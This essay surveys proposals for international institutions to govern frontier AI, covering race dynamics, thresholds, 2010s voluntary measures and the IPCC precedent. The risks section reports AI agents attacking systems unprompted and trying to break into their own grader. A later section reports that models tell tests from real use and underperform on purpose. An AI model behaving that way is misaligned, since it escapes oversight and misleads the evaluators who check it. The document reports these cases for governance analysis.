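# Institutional designs for governing frontier AI development and their precedents

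## What would an institution for governing frontier AI have to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and few companies can afford to train them. Frontier AI governance is the attempt by governments, companies and international bodies to control how developers build and release these models. Political scientists use "regime" for the rules, organisations and habits by which states and others manage an issue, and "regime complex" for several overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. Scholars, politicians and company executives have proposed dozens of new institutions for AI, many modelled on existing bodies for nuclear power, climate science, aviation or finance.

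The term "frontier AI" spread in 2023. Writers in the mid-2010s used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "high-level machine intelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that can do whatever skilled people can, and "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Definitions of the frontier

The exact definition of frontier AI is not settled. A frontier model is commonly defined as one that performs a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, use this wording, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead defines the term by danger, as highly capable foundation models (general models on which others build applications) that could have abilities "sufficient to pose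 severe risks to public safety". The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because developers have to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. The related term "general-purpose AI" emphasises breadth of ability, while "foundation model" emphasises a model's place in the supply chain, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

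Over time, the relative definition and the danger-based one come to cover different models. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier in the relative sense, but it is still as useful to someone designing a pathogen. It would therefore automatically fall outside a law that covers only the leading models but remain under one that names dangerous abilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes the relative approach, sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on the models.

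### The dangers

A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. It is still unclear how much trouble such a novice would have getting the materials.

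Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for it. The evidence changed somewhat in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The incident makes Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, fear that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

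A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, up to and including human extinction. Writers on the subject disagree about how much of an institution's attention it deserves. The World Internet Conference ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and believes the conditions for a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of these risks depends on which protections developers install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, an institution would have to govern developers' conduct, but competition pushes developers to be less careful.

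### The race between developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back for safety and racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this choice as advocates of racing see it. The paper is mainly concerned with rival states, but the same logic applies to companies. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
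|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers prefer 3 each to 2 each. Yet A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

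A promise to hold back does not help, since each side gains by breaking it. An outside body could change this by fining every racer 3 points. Racing alone would then bring 1 point instead of 4, racing together would bring each side −1 instead of 2, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did. But fines only work if someone can see who is racing. This is why verification, meaning outside checks that a party is keeping its promises, comes up in nearly every serious proposal.

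Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject the table. They lower the value of joint racing to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone to 3, because rivals may steal or sabotage the leader's work before its lead turns into dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because on their numbers racing never does worse than holding back. Both yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a developer with any doubt about its rival still has reason to race. Their stronger argument is that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so neither can treat the other's choice as fixed.

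Whether developers face a dilemma depends on the odds of disaster. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2 each, while a lone unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. Without a risk of disaster, both players do better if both are unsafe. Two safe players earn more over the whole game than two unsafe players only if the maximum risk a player can accumulate exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. This threshold applies to the game, not to the AI industry, but it explains why people who think disaster is very unlikely see AI development as ordinary competition rather than a dilemma.

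Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government. Each firm picks a speed of development between 0 and 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Starting level with safety, the firms do better by keeping pace with it together than by racing together when

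λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where λ is the effective rate of disaster under racing. The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by slowing down. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome, and at high risk racing by both firms stops being stable. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, and what each firm expects of the other decides which one occurs. Secrecy makes restraint harder: if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a longer lead before the rival responds. An institution that did nothing except reveal what companies have built internally would thus already make restraint easier, at least in this model of two firms.

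Developers describe their own position in similar terms. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei's September 2026 plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, a step a company can take by itself. It then moves to common limits among companies in democracies, parts of which would need government support to be legal, and then to agreement with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leading company may well benefit from a slowdown that keeps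 its competitors behind it. This objection concerns who should run an institution and does not remove the pressure against slowing down alone.

A related problem would remain even if developers weren't racing each other. Safety research benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing for it, so each developer is tempted to leave the expense to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this free-riding separately from race dynamics. Addressing free-riding requires shared funding rather than the mutual restraint needed to address a race.

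### Why one country's rules are not enough

A government can fine AI developers on its own territory but not those abroad, whose models reach its citizens anyway. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that because the use of AI products, accidents and misuse all cross borders, national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. Governments also fear that strict rules will make them fall behind other countries, so they face the same competitive pressure as the developers. Bengio and colleagues also warn of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to wherever the rules are laxer.

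The concentration of AI development in two countries weakens the case for international governance. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so two governments could regulate most of the field. Export controls on chips, or conditions on access to a large market, extend a single country's influence further. The concentration may not last, however. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which allows more people to build a dangerous one. International rules also have drawbacks, including slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment.

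### Seven tasks

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models according to the task each would perform.

| Task | What such a body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establishes an agreed account of the facts without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
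| Political consensus and norms | Gives states a forum for agreeing on aims and informal standards | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and helps states to apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement | Monitors, licenses, restricts or bans | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Emergency response | Watches for instability, gives warning, coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
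| Joint research | Pools money and talent for a common project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Sharing of benefits | Gives access to a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

These tasks act on different parts of the problem. Enforcement lowers the reward for racing alone. A scientific body can change what the players believe about the odds of disaster without changing the rewards. In the experimental game, those beliefs determined whether the players faced a dilemma at all. Joint research addresses free-riding. Maas and Villalobos report a strategic argument by Stafford and Trager for sharing benefits, which is that a country far behind in the race may agree to stop if the leader grants it access to the technology. However, sharing could also spread dangerous abilities.

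Each of the other models has a weakness too. A political forum that admits everyone tends to agree on very little, but one that leaves out a major power such as China may achieve nothing. An emergency body acts only after a dangerous system is in use, which may be too late. One organisation can perform several tasks, and Ho and colleagues assign the tasks they identify to four bodies. Enforcement, which requires the most from states, has attracted especially many proposals, probably because it changes incentives most directly.

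### Thresholds and legal force

Any rule for frontier AI must define which models it covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of training. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, so their duties under the rule can start early. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a very large amount of training computation as an initial way to identify models that deserve attention, and some current laws include such thresholds. But training computation is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

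A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Companies use such thresholds in "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a certain ability, the company adds certain protections or holds the model back. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents of this kind. Capability thresholds track danger more closely than computation thresholds do, but they depend on pre-release testing for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability. Testing a finished model also comes late, because the model could already be stolen by then. The two kinds of threshold work best together, with computation used to choose which models to test and the test results used to determine what the developer must do.

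The force of a rule depends on its legal form. Soft law consists of principles, codes and pledges that no court enforces. States and companies can agree on it quickly and revise it easily, and it can shape behaviour, but it barely changes the lone racer's payoff of 4 in the payoff table. It helps most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where restraint depends on expectations. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts and regulators enforce within its jurisdiction. It is more likely than an executive order to survive a change of government. A 2023 US executive order required companies to share safety details about powerful models with the government, but that duty ended when the presidency changed hands. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and it usually affects companies only through the national laws that implement it. Maas and Villalobos observe that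 US policy has been moving away from treaties towards nonbinding agreements, a trend that anyone proposing a treaty body has to take into account.

### Arguing from precedent

AI institutions are too young to have much of a record, so designers study older ones. *Advanced AI governance*, a survey of the field, lists historical case studies as an established line of research, covering how technologies spread, which attempts to govern them got started, and which policy tools worked. Precedents also help politically, because a minister can picture "an IAEA for AI" more easily than a diagram of a new organisation.

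A precedent is useful if the problem it addressed resembles that of governing frontier AI in the respects that made the precedent work. Inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. Incentives matter as much as the thing being governed. Maas and Villalobos cite critics of a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, who argue that the wartime project had a single goal, while safety researchers do not agree on theirs.

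People more often go wrong on timing, because they tend to copy an institution's mature form and forget how long it took to develop. Nearly two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but received some of its most important inspection powers only in 1997. Conditions have also changed, and states now often prefer to assign a new problem to an existing organisation instead of founding another.

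An institution's survival does not prove that it worked. Many treaties have fallen short of their stated purposes, and Maas and Villalobos largely leave the effectiveness of their seven models to further research. Some of the precedents that designers cite were only proposals. A 1946 American plan would have given an Atomic Development Authority a world monopoly over nuclear activities. The authority was never created, but it still serves as a model for a single international AI project.

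## What governed advanced AI in the mid-2010s?

Between 2014 and 2017, no country's law required a company to test an advanced AI system for dangerous abilities, report on it or hold it back. Under ordinary law, customers could still sue a company whose product injured them, and privacy regulators could step in when a company mishandled personal data. The measures specific to advanced AI were nearly all voluntary and came from companies, researchers, the White House and a few international bodies.

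| Measure | Who it bound | To what | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board (agreed 2014) | Google | Preventing abuse of DeepMind's technology | No publicly known remedy |
| OpenAI's non-profit status (2015) | OpenAI's directors | Its charitable purpose | A state attorney general could go to court |
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Member companies, loosely | Joint work on good practice | No penalty |
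| Future of Life Institute open letter (2015) | Signatories, morally | Support for safety research | No penalty |
| Future of Life Institute grants (2015) | Funded researchers | The research they had proposed | Funding could stop |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Signatories, morally | 23 general principles | No penalty |
| White House report (2016) | No developer | Recommendations, mostly to federal agencies | No penalty |
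| UN talks on autonomous weapons (from 2014) | No state | Discussion only | No penalty |
| IEEE ethics standards (from 2016) | Organisations that chose to adopt them | Procedures for designing systems | No penalty, unless a contract required the standard |

### Companies

Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Three years later, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, the early investor Jaan Tallinn recalled that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest. DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

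The board was thus a condition of the company's sale, which seems firmer than a pledge in a press release. But even if the contract included the promise, the buyer now owned the company it had made the promise to.

DeepMind refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had formally met. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2016 that the company had convened the board and was using it, for the time being, to educate its members. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the subject, defended the silence. He thought doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly, since the board was meant for long-term issues. He may have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether the board was working carefully or doing nothing.

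DeepMind's second board, for its health projects, was much more open. Its members were public and unpaid, they could speak freely, and they planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had broken general privacy law in handling patients' data with DeepMind's app Streams. This was the only official finding of a breach, and it was against the hospital, DeepMind's customer. The regulator asked the hospital to sign an undertaking and imposed no fine. DeepMind had repeatedly promised not to share data with its parent company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*, yet in 2018 Google took control of the app. The health board could and did criticise the company publicly, but it could not block a decision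 by the owner.

The main ethics board left no public record of a decision. DeepMind spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence from Google. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group.

OpenAI tried to solve the problem of ownership by having no owners. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other Silicon Valley figures pledged $1 billion to it in December 2015. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) described it as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and called for AI to be spread widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day of its release, with the wording that AI should be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible".

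Unlike the other company measures, non-profit status had an outside enforcer. The directors of an American charity have to serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. But OpenAI's purpose was to benefit humanity, and a board could honestly believe that almost any strategy served it, including raising a great deal of money. In 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions before allowing the change. The legal duty therefore influenced the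 terms of the change, ten years after OpenAI's founding, but did not prevent it.

DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice together. It had no power to inspect or punish its members. The Guardian reported in January 2017 that it had not done much so far and that Apple was about to join. The Partnership still exists, and by 2023 it was working on shared safety protocols for large AI models. These protocols remain voluntary.

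### Researchers

The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, organised much of what researchers did about AI governance in these years. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers. The letter contained no request to stop or slow AI development, which helps explain why so many could agree to it.

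Musk then gave the institute $10 million. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million, most of it from his gift, to 37 research projects, and a smaller round followed in 2018. The money eased the free-riding problem but did not change the race between developers. Even so, it was a large sum for the field at the time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers on technical safety, most of them recent arrivals. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. Larger gifts soon followed, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

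The institute held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for DNA research in 1975. The organisers collected proposed principles for AI and kept those that at least 90% of the participants supported. These became the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Hassabis signed them, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director.

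Several of the principles address the same dangers as later proposals for institutions. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. People should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact and put strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

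The principle on cutting corners is a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section. Nobody was assigned to check whether signatories kept it, and the principles don't define "strict" controls, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that created no duties. They were more successful as a model, since companies, governments and international organisations published dozens of similar lists in the following years.

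### Governments and international bodies

The US government made its main statement on governing AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Before the report came out, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. Most of the report is about self-driving cars, drones, jobs, fairness and research funding. It recommends that regulators check whether existing rules cover the risks that AI adds, and adapt them if they don't.

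The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It expected work on present security, privacy and safety problems, along with some research on long-term questions, to build the capacity to handle more extreme problems later. The council also wanted the government to watch for milestones in AI research around the world, for early warning if policy had to change.

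The report imposed no duties on developers. A companion report it recommended, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared in December, a month before the administration left office. The next administration kept some of the coordinating arrangements. The White House set up a Select Committee on AI in 2018 and made it permanent in January 2021.

In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that called for an EU agency for AI with technical, legal and ethical expertise. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was free to ignore it. Stix (2021) points out in *Foundations for the Future* that the AI Act the Commission proposed four years later did not include a central supervisory agency.

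The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members can add protocols on new kinds of weapons, as they had done for blinding lasers. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and formal talks from 2017. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024, first published in 2019) reports that the great powers showed little interest. The convention could not have enforced a protocol anyway. The members adopted non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but the talks continued into the mid-2020s without producing a protocol. Even a successful protocol would have covered only one use of AI and would not have limited what a civilian company could build.

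The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. The first draft of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, had a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, which was unusual for a standards body. In 2021 the initiative led to a standard, IEEE 7000, for taking ethical concerns into account in system design. Engineers can follow such a standard fairly easily for a product with a known purpose, but it is less clear how to apply it to a general-purpose model whose uses and abilities they don't know in advance.

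Other international bodies had even less to do with general AI. The UN's International Telecommunication Union held annual AI summits from 2017, but its powers cover matters such as radio infrastructure, and states had resisted its attempts to expand its role in governing the internet.

### Baum's survey of general-AI projects

It was unclear how many organisations were trying to build general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find and describe them all from a policy perspective. Baum used only published information. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey, the sources included 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches. For each project, Baum recorded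 the type of institution, countries, size, goals, military connections, work on safety and whether it published its code.

The survey found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were at companies or universities, and few had military connections. Almost all were in the United States or its allies, which would make it easier to agree on rules. However, most projects published their code, so people anywhere could continue the work. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic programme to simulate the brain. Companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, and they were more likely to work on safety. Academic projects tended to aim at knowledge, and most did no safety work.

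Only 15 of the 45 projects were active on safety, which Rhodes and Kemp cite as a sign of how little the field was doing. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, later rechecked the data and searched more widely, including in databases of start-ups and shared code. They found 25 more projects running in 2017 and counted 13 active projects on the original list.

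| | Projects | Active on safety | Acknowledged the issue | Dismissed it | No public position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 list, recoded | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| All known 2017 projects | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 projects | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The last column has the largest figure in every row. The researchers found no statement on safety for more than half of the projects, though some of these may have worked on safety without saying so. Few projects were dismissive of safety.

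I would be wrong to read the counts as shares of the field's effort, too, because each project counts once whatever its size.

In 2020 the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI, which mattered most in hindsight, were collaborating on safety research. But a project counted as "active" on safety if it made some dedicated effort, and at OpenAI at the end of 2016 that effort may have been a single post.

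Fitzgerald and colleagues also question the idea of a race. Many projects shared staff, parent organisations or research, and six of the nine projects in 2020 with a Chinese base or partner also involved the United States. The researchers found no public evidence of a military pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes, though a secret programme would not have appeared in their sources.

### Was general AI "ungoverned"?

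Rhodes and Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compared how the world governs global catastrophic risks, from asteroids to nuclear war. They divided the dangers of AI into cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, described by the research group AI Impacts, defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

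Rhodes and Kemp found a non-binding manual on cyberwarfare that only NATO members had endorsed and an information security agreement with six member states. Autonomous weapons at least had a forum, but they wrote that the development of high-level machine intelligence "is ungoverned" and called it the most neglected area of international AI law. Companies and expert communities had filled the gap with self-regulation and lists of principles, but Rhodes and Kemp doubted that the principles would do much about catastrophic uses.

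The word is accurate for international law, which Rhodes and Kemp were mainly assessing, but too strong as a description of everything that influenced developers. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, cite the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argued in 2016 that liability for harm gave AI companies some reason to be careful, especially since much of the research took place in large, visible companies such as Google. This incentive was weakest for the catastrophic risks that worried Rhodes and Kemp, because a company can't pay for damage greater than its worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to sue in.

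### The argument over early regulation

Many experts at the time thought governments were right to leave general AI alone. The best-known statement of this view came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that began in 2014 and appoints a panel every five years to assess the field. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, opposed "more" or "stricter" regulation and preferred policies that encourage innovation and spread expertise.

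One of the panel's arguments was that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI isn't any one thing and its risks differ between, say, cars and hospitals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* quotes this conclusion and agrees with it. The argument is persuasive for the specialised systems of 2016, but weaker for a single model that can do many different tasks, because its developer is an obvious place to apply a rule.

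The panel also feared that regulation would stifle innovation or drive it abroad. As evidence, *Guidelines for the Future*, the closing part of its report, cites a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. Companies in the United States and Germany took more responsibility for privacy themselves, under laws with broader goals, tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement. The study supports one kind of regulation over another, but it does not support having no regulation. None of the voluntary measures for advanced AI included the transparency or enforcement that had worked in Germany.

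Others based their arguments on the pace of change. Perry and Uuk report that Guihot and colleagues (2017) preferred soft law, arguing that attempts to make laws future-proof tend to fail and that early bans harm a field in the long run. A speaker quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection by the Berkeley AI safety institute MIRI, is more relaxed, saying that if general AI is three or five decades away, later generations will see it coming and figure it out.

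In *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief, Bostrom and six colleagues argued for preparing early for risks from AI, synthetic biology and other technologies. They pointed out that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. A government that waits until a technology is close may have too little time to respond. They also expected governments to do too little, because the costs of regulation fall on a few companies, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread over everyone, including people not yet born. Risks that have never materialised also attract little attention.

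The brief includes a rough calculation of what prevention is worth:

- World output was $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, all future output is worth 70 / 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion today.
- A 10% chance of a technological catastrophe within a century is about 0.1% a year.
- If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the total value, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 0.1 × $2,300 trillion, or about $230 billion a year.

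The paper rounds this down to at least $200 billion. The result depends heavily on the 10% probability, which comes from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who probably worried about such risks more than most people. That figure also covers all technologies together, and the value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't show whether a particular policy would prevent it. But even if the true probability were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would be over $2 billion a year, far more than anyone was spending on AI safety.

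The paper described many of the risks as too uncertain for policies against specific outcomes, so its proposals were modest: research, an independent review, a place for scientists to report safety concerns anonymously, and compulsory insurance for research institutes in dangerous fields. Some writers went further and called for university review boards, a treaty or worldwide surveillance of AI projects.

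The two sides agreed on research and monitoring, so they were closer than the word "regulation" suggests. They disagreed about whether experience with ordinary AI would teach governments enough in time. The National Science and Technology Council believed that it would, and that the same policies were right whether or not AI posed a catastrophic risk. The second claim does not hold for everything in the Oxford brief, since there is little reason to insure a laboratory against a global catastrophe unless one is possible. The council's covering letter called broadly applicable, human-level machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and general-purpose models already do much of the work that the council did not expect machines to do within it.

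Early action had a drawback. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, as Stix observes, and one designed in 2016 might have been built around self-driving cars or robots. But Stix also notes that when change is unexpected, governments tend to use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than developing new ones. In 2021 there were still few government institutions devoted to AI, and the international ones worked mainly through non-binding rules.

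## How did the climate regime work by 2015?

By the end of 2015, climate change had a 27-year-old scientific panel, a framework treaty that nearly every country had joined and two further agreements on cutting emissions, while advanced AI had little beyond voluntary pledges. The ozone layer had its own treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsor the scientific assessments for both climate and ozone, and largely the same governments negotiated the two sets of rules. Countries have since ended nearly all uses of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls, but greenhouse gas emissions are about 50% higher than in 1990.

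### How the IPCC writes a report

WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments, and scientists write its reports without pay from the panel. They assess published research, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Each writes a long report with a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report completes the cycle. The first five sets of reports came out in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007 and 2013–14, so a cycle took between five and seven years.

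A report goes through these steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline. Politics enters even here: according to *Governmental approval*, an account of the process, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel".
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who run the panel choose among them.
3. The authors write a first draft on their own, and outside experts comment on it. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allowed eight weeks for this.
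4. Experts and governments comment on a second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure that the authors deal properly with the comments. Under the rules in IPCC (2024), they do not help to draft the report.
5. Governments comment on the summary for policymakers once more, then meet the authors and approve it line by line.

The IPCC's 2013 report on physical science had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors (Hicks and Ward, 2013, *IPCC report writing process*). Governments had agreed on the outline in 2009, and reviewers sent in over 50,000 comments. The final meeting, in Stockholm, took four days.

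Governments discuss only the summary line by line. They "accept" the long report behind it. IPCC (2018) defines acceptance to mean that the report has not been discussed line by line but still presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

Governments approve each summary by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters of the full report. Governments can therefore delete a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. In April 2014, for example, governments removed figures from a summary that grouped countries by income and showed where emissions had grown. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

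In return, governments have endorsed the science and find it awkward to dispute later. The commitment is not very strong, though. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

Some mistakes still get through this much checking. The panel's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and two rounds of review did not remove the error. After the error became public, an association of national science academies examined the panel's procedures, and the panel changed several of them.

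### From the framework convention to Paris

Governments negotiate their response to the IPCC's findings under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they adopted in 1992. The IPCC has no say in what they decide. A framework convention sets a goal and a procedure and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. The goal of this one was to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. All members had to report their emissions, and rich countries also had a non-binding aim of returning theirs to 1990 levels by 2000. The members meet every year and decide nearly everything by consensus because they have never agreed on voting rules.

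The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. These countries could trade allowances with one another or pay for cuts in poorer countries, which had no targets. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%.

The penalty depended on there being a next period and on the country still being in it. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew before the first period had ended. The United States signed but never ratified. Its Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and by the mid-2000s China, which had no target, was the world's largest emitter. The countries that stayed met their targets as a group, but mostly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed in the early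 1990s, before the protocol existed.

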